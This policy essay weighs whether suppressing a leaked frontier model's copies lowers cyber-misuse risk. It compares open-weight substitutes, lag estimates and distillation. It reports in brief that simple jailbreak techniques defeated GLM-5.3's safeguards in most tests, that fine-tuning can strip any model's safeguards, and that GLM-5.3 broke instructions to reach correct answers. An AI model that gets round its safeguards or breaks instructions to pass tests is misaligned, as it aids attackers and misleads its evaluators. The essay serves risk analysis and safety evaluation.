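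An 80% cut is also an optimistic assumption. Closing the piracy site kino.to reduced Germans' visits to pirate sites by 4.5%, and a cut of that size would lower the 63% risk to 62%. Even an 80% cut helps less if it is temporary. If the one-in-a-thousand chance covers six months and the cut lasts only six weeks, the risk for 1,000 people falls from 63% to about 56%.

The formula assumes that one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's chances. In practice, someone who finds a method that works may publish it, which raises p for everybody. A repair lowers p for everybody, including people whom enforcement never reaches. In the formula, halving p does about as much good as halving N.

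A catastrophe usually takes several steps, so p is the product of the chances of completing each one. Similarly, Lambert points out that an attacker with a working browser exploit must still plant it on a website that victims visit. Five steps with a 25% chance each give a p of about one in a thousand. If a better model raised each chance to 50%, p would be 32 times as high, and stopping 80% of users would offset only a fivefold increase.

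### Casual and determined users

People who download a leaked model differ greatly in skill and persistence. Suppose 100 determined users each have an independent 1% chance of causing great harm, and enforcement stops 20 of them. The chance that at least one succeeds falls only from 63% to 55%.

Suppose there are also 10,000 casual users with a one-in-a-million chance each, and enforcement stops 80% of them. The total number of users drops by 79%, which would look like a great success in a study that counted users. But the risk falls only from 64% to 55%, because the 100 determined users account for nearly all of it.

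Enforcement tends to deter casual users more than determined ones because most measures make misuse inconvenient, not impossible. When a link stops working, casual users give up, but determined users keep looking and tend to know where else to look. Organised groups can also get round restrictions more easily, as they seem to have done in the Czech methamphetamine market.

Safeguards built into a model have the same weakness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that training burdensome enough.

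The methamphetamine shortage of 1995 is the main exception in the evidence from other markets, because it seems to have affected heavy users too. But drug producers have to keep buying ingredients, which makes them much easier to cut off than someone who needs one server for a few days to run a leaked model.

Stopping casual users may become more valuable as models improve, because a capable model can supply skills that its user lacks. If each of the 10,000 casual users had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing great harm, together they would be about as dangerous as the 100 determined ones. Stopping all the casual users would then reduce the risk from 87% to 63%.

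### What open-weight models already allow

If enforcement stops users from running a leaked model, they may turn to an open-weight one. Suppose the best open-weight model already gives each of the 100 determined users a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and the leaked model would raise it to 1%. The risk that at least one succeeds is 63% with the leak, and even perfect suppression would only reduce it to 39%. If enforcement denies the leaked model to a fifth of the users, the risk is 60% if those users switch to the open-weight model and 55% if they give up.

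Criminals were already interested in open-weight models before GLM-5.3 was released. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. Forum talk doesn't show how many attacks followed, but these hackers would know where to find a substitute for a leaked model.

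GLM-5.3 is the best-documented substitute for use in hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the study's figures. One test asked models to build complete exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Claude Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour of their own time. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them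 into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The 12% is a success rate per attempt, so it cannot be used as p, because a user can try many times. Ten independent attempts at that rate would give a chance of just over 70% of at least one working exploit. Real attempts are not independent, though, since a model may succeed repeatedly on easy flaws and never on hard ones. Known flaws also usually have patches already.

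Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended keeping such models restricted, so outside tests are useful. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test on Firefox that imitated an unsophisticated attacker. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version and needed 12 in its fastest attempt. No provider's safeguards interfered. The widely quoted cost of $1,000 per version leaves out most of the more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on the Firefox work, much of it on preparation. They spent about the same on Chrome but never broke into it.

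*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular also had mixed results with GLM-5.3. The model carried out some multistage attacks, but in separate tests it broke instructions to get the right answer. Cheating can inflate a test score, though an attacker would not care how the model got in.

Together these tests suggest that by September 2026 a leak of Mythos Preview would have added little to what hackers could already do. A leak of a newer model could still have added a lot. In August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the restricted model that followed Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws, but at turning them into attacks it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Those two scores come from the same benchmark as Anthropic's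 12%, but are so much higher that they probably include credit for incomplete exploits.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

If open-weight models will soon match a leaked model, suppressing the leak can prevent the added danger only until then. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

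Open-weight models usually lag the best closed models by a few months in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculates an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with about three in an October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows that the lag varies widely between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December.

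Hacking ability may take longer to spread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Lee and Barry estimated the lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The ranges overlap and the tests differ, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

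The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and one from February 2026 in hacking, which implies lags of about six and four months.

Averages may also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large improvement on earlier models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Less than five months later, in late August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it on the exploit tests.

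The real window could be longer for two reasons. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer estimate may be closer to practical ability. Researchers also usually measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but a thief might take the model months earlier. If a thief leaked a model three months before its planned release and open-weight models caught up four months after that release, the leak would add danger for seven months.

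Enforcement can achieve only a limited amount, even over a fairly long window. Keeping a fifth of determined users away from a leaked model for six months adds up to the same total time without access as keeping all of them away for about 5.2 weeks.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation can shorten the lag without a leak. According to the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens of answers from American models over millions of exchanges. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and conclude that it significantly shortens their development times.

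They accuse Moonshot, for instance, of using answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Going by Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was publicly available by about 9 June, and Moonshot planned to release K3's weights at the end of July. If the accusation is right and the release was on time, a rival trained partly on an American model's answers could be downloaded about seven weeks after that model became public.

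According to the advisory, this is hard to stop because the companies send requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switch automatically to another route when a developer blocks one. The agencies recommend looking for accounts with unusually heavy use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The last measure could harm customers who are wrongly suspected.

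All three recommendations depend on the developer running the model. Someone with leaked weights could generate as many training examples as their chips allowed, without the developer seeing any of them. Suppressing public copies would not stop a laboratory that already had the weights from training a distilled model, which might become the open-weight substitute that everyone else uses.

How much ability a copy inherits is disputed. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April White House memorandum saying that such copies do not match the original's full performance, though they can appear comparable on some tests. The larger gap on private benchmarks fits that description. Lebovic replies that the memorandum's claim is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking abilities. Both could be right, since a copy may equal its source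 at one skill and fall well short at others.

### Whether the delay is worth its cost

The case for delay depends on defences improving in the meantime, since otherwise delay would only postpone the harm. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. Suppose repairs halve each determined user's chance of success by the end of that lag. If enforcement delayed all 100 users until then, the risk would fall from 63% to 39%, but if it delayed only a fifth of them, the risk would fall to 60%.

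Small reductions in the chance of an attack can still be worth paying for. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, roughly as much as NotPetya, lowering its chance from 63% to 55% would be worth about $800 million, even though the attack would remain more likely than not.

Sceptics doubt that a delay of a few months makes much difference. The security expert Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. He uses this to argue against releasing dangerous abilities openly, but it also suggests that some defenders would barely benefit from a four-month delay. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 but held the weights back for only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

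Lambert questions whether a leak would have been so bad. Writing more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of change and argued that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. After October's rush of critical disclosures, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it. His argument is some evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but a quiet month is weak evidence about rare events. An attack that happens once a year on average will not occur in about 92% of months.

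The burden on lawful users depends heavily on what a government restricts. Nobody outside the developer has a right to leaked weights, so removing copies from a hosting site places almost no burden on lawful users. Blocking addresses or checking everyone who rents a server burdens them more. Restricting open-weight models to prolong the delay would burden them most, and many objections to enforcement are about this restriction.

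Suppression would also hurt defenders who use open-weight models. In AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 completed tasks for $6.12 each, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model of similar ability. Defenders who run open-weight models themselves can also keep their data in-house, as Hugging Face did when it was broken into in July. Casper and colleagues write that outside researchers need open weights for some safety work, and cite independent studies of DeepSeek's R1 as an example.

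Gomes is most concerned about countries that cannot train leading models. These countries can adapt an open-weight model to their own languages and institutions, but restrictions would leave them dependent on a few foreign cloud companies.

A delay of a few months can therefore justify a quick, narrow effort against copies of a leaked model, particularly if defenders are already making repairs. It is a much weaker reason to restrict open-weight models in general. A government would have to keep those restrictions for as long as it wanted the delay to last, and foreign developers could end the delay by publishing a comparable model.
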